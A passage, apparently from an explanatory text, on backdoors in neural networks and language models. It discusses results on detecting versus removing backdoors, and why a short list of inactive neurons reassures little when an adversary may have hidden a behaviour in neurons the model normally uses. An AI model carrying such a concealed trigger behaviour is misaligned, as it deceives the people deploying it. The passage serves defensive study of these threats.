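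Nobody has proved the same for a language model in which training adjusts every layer. The theorem rules out detecting a backdoor but not removing it. Goldwasser and other colleagues later showed that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it.

None of this applies to accidental gaps, because nobody arranged for them to look normal. The lawsuit circuit in the email sorter is left over from earlier training, and nobody tried to place its second half in neurons that sorting also uses. Inactive neurons are a reasonable place to start looking for such leftovers, although there is little evidence that failures concentrate there, and most of it comes from image networks. If the company got its model from a developer it trusts, it can use the list to help decide what to read and test first. If the model came from an unknown source, a short list should give the company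 little reassurance, because someone hiding a behaviour could have kept the list short.
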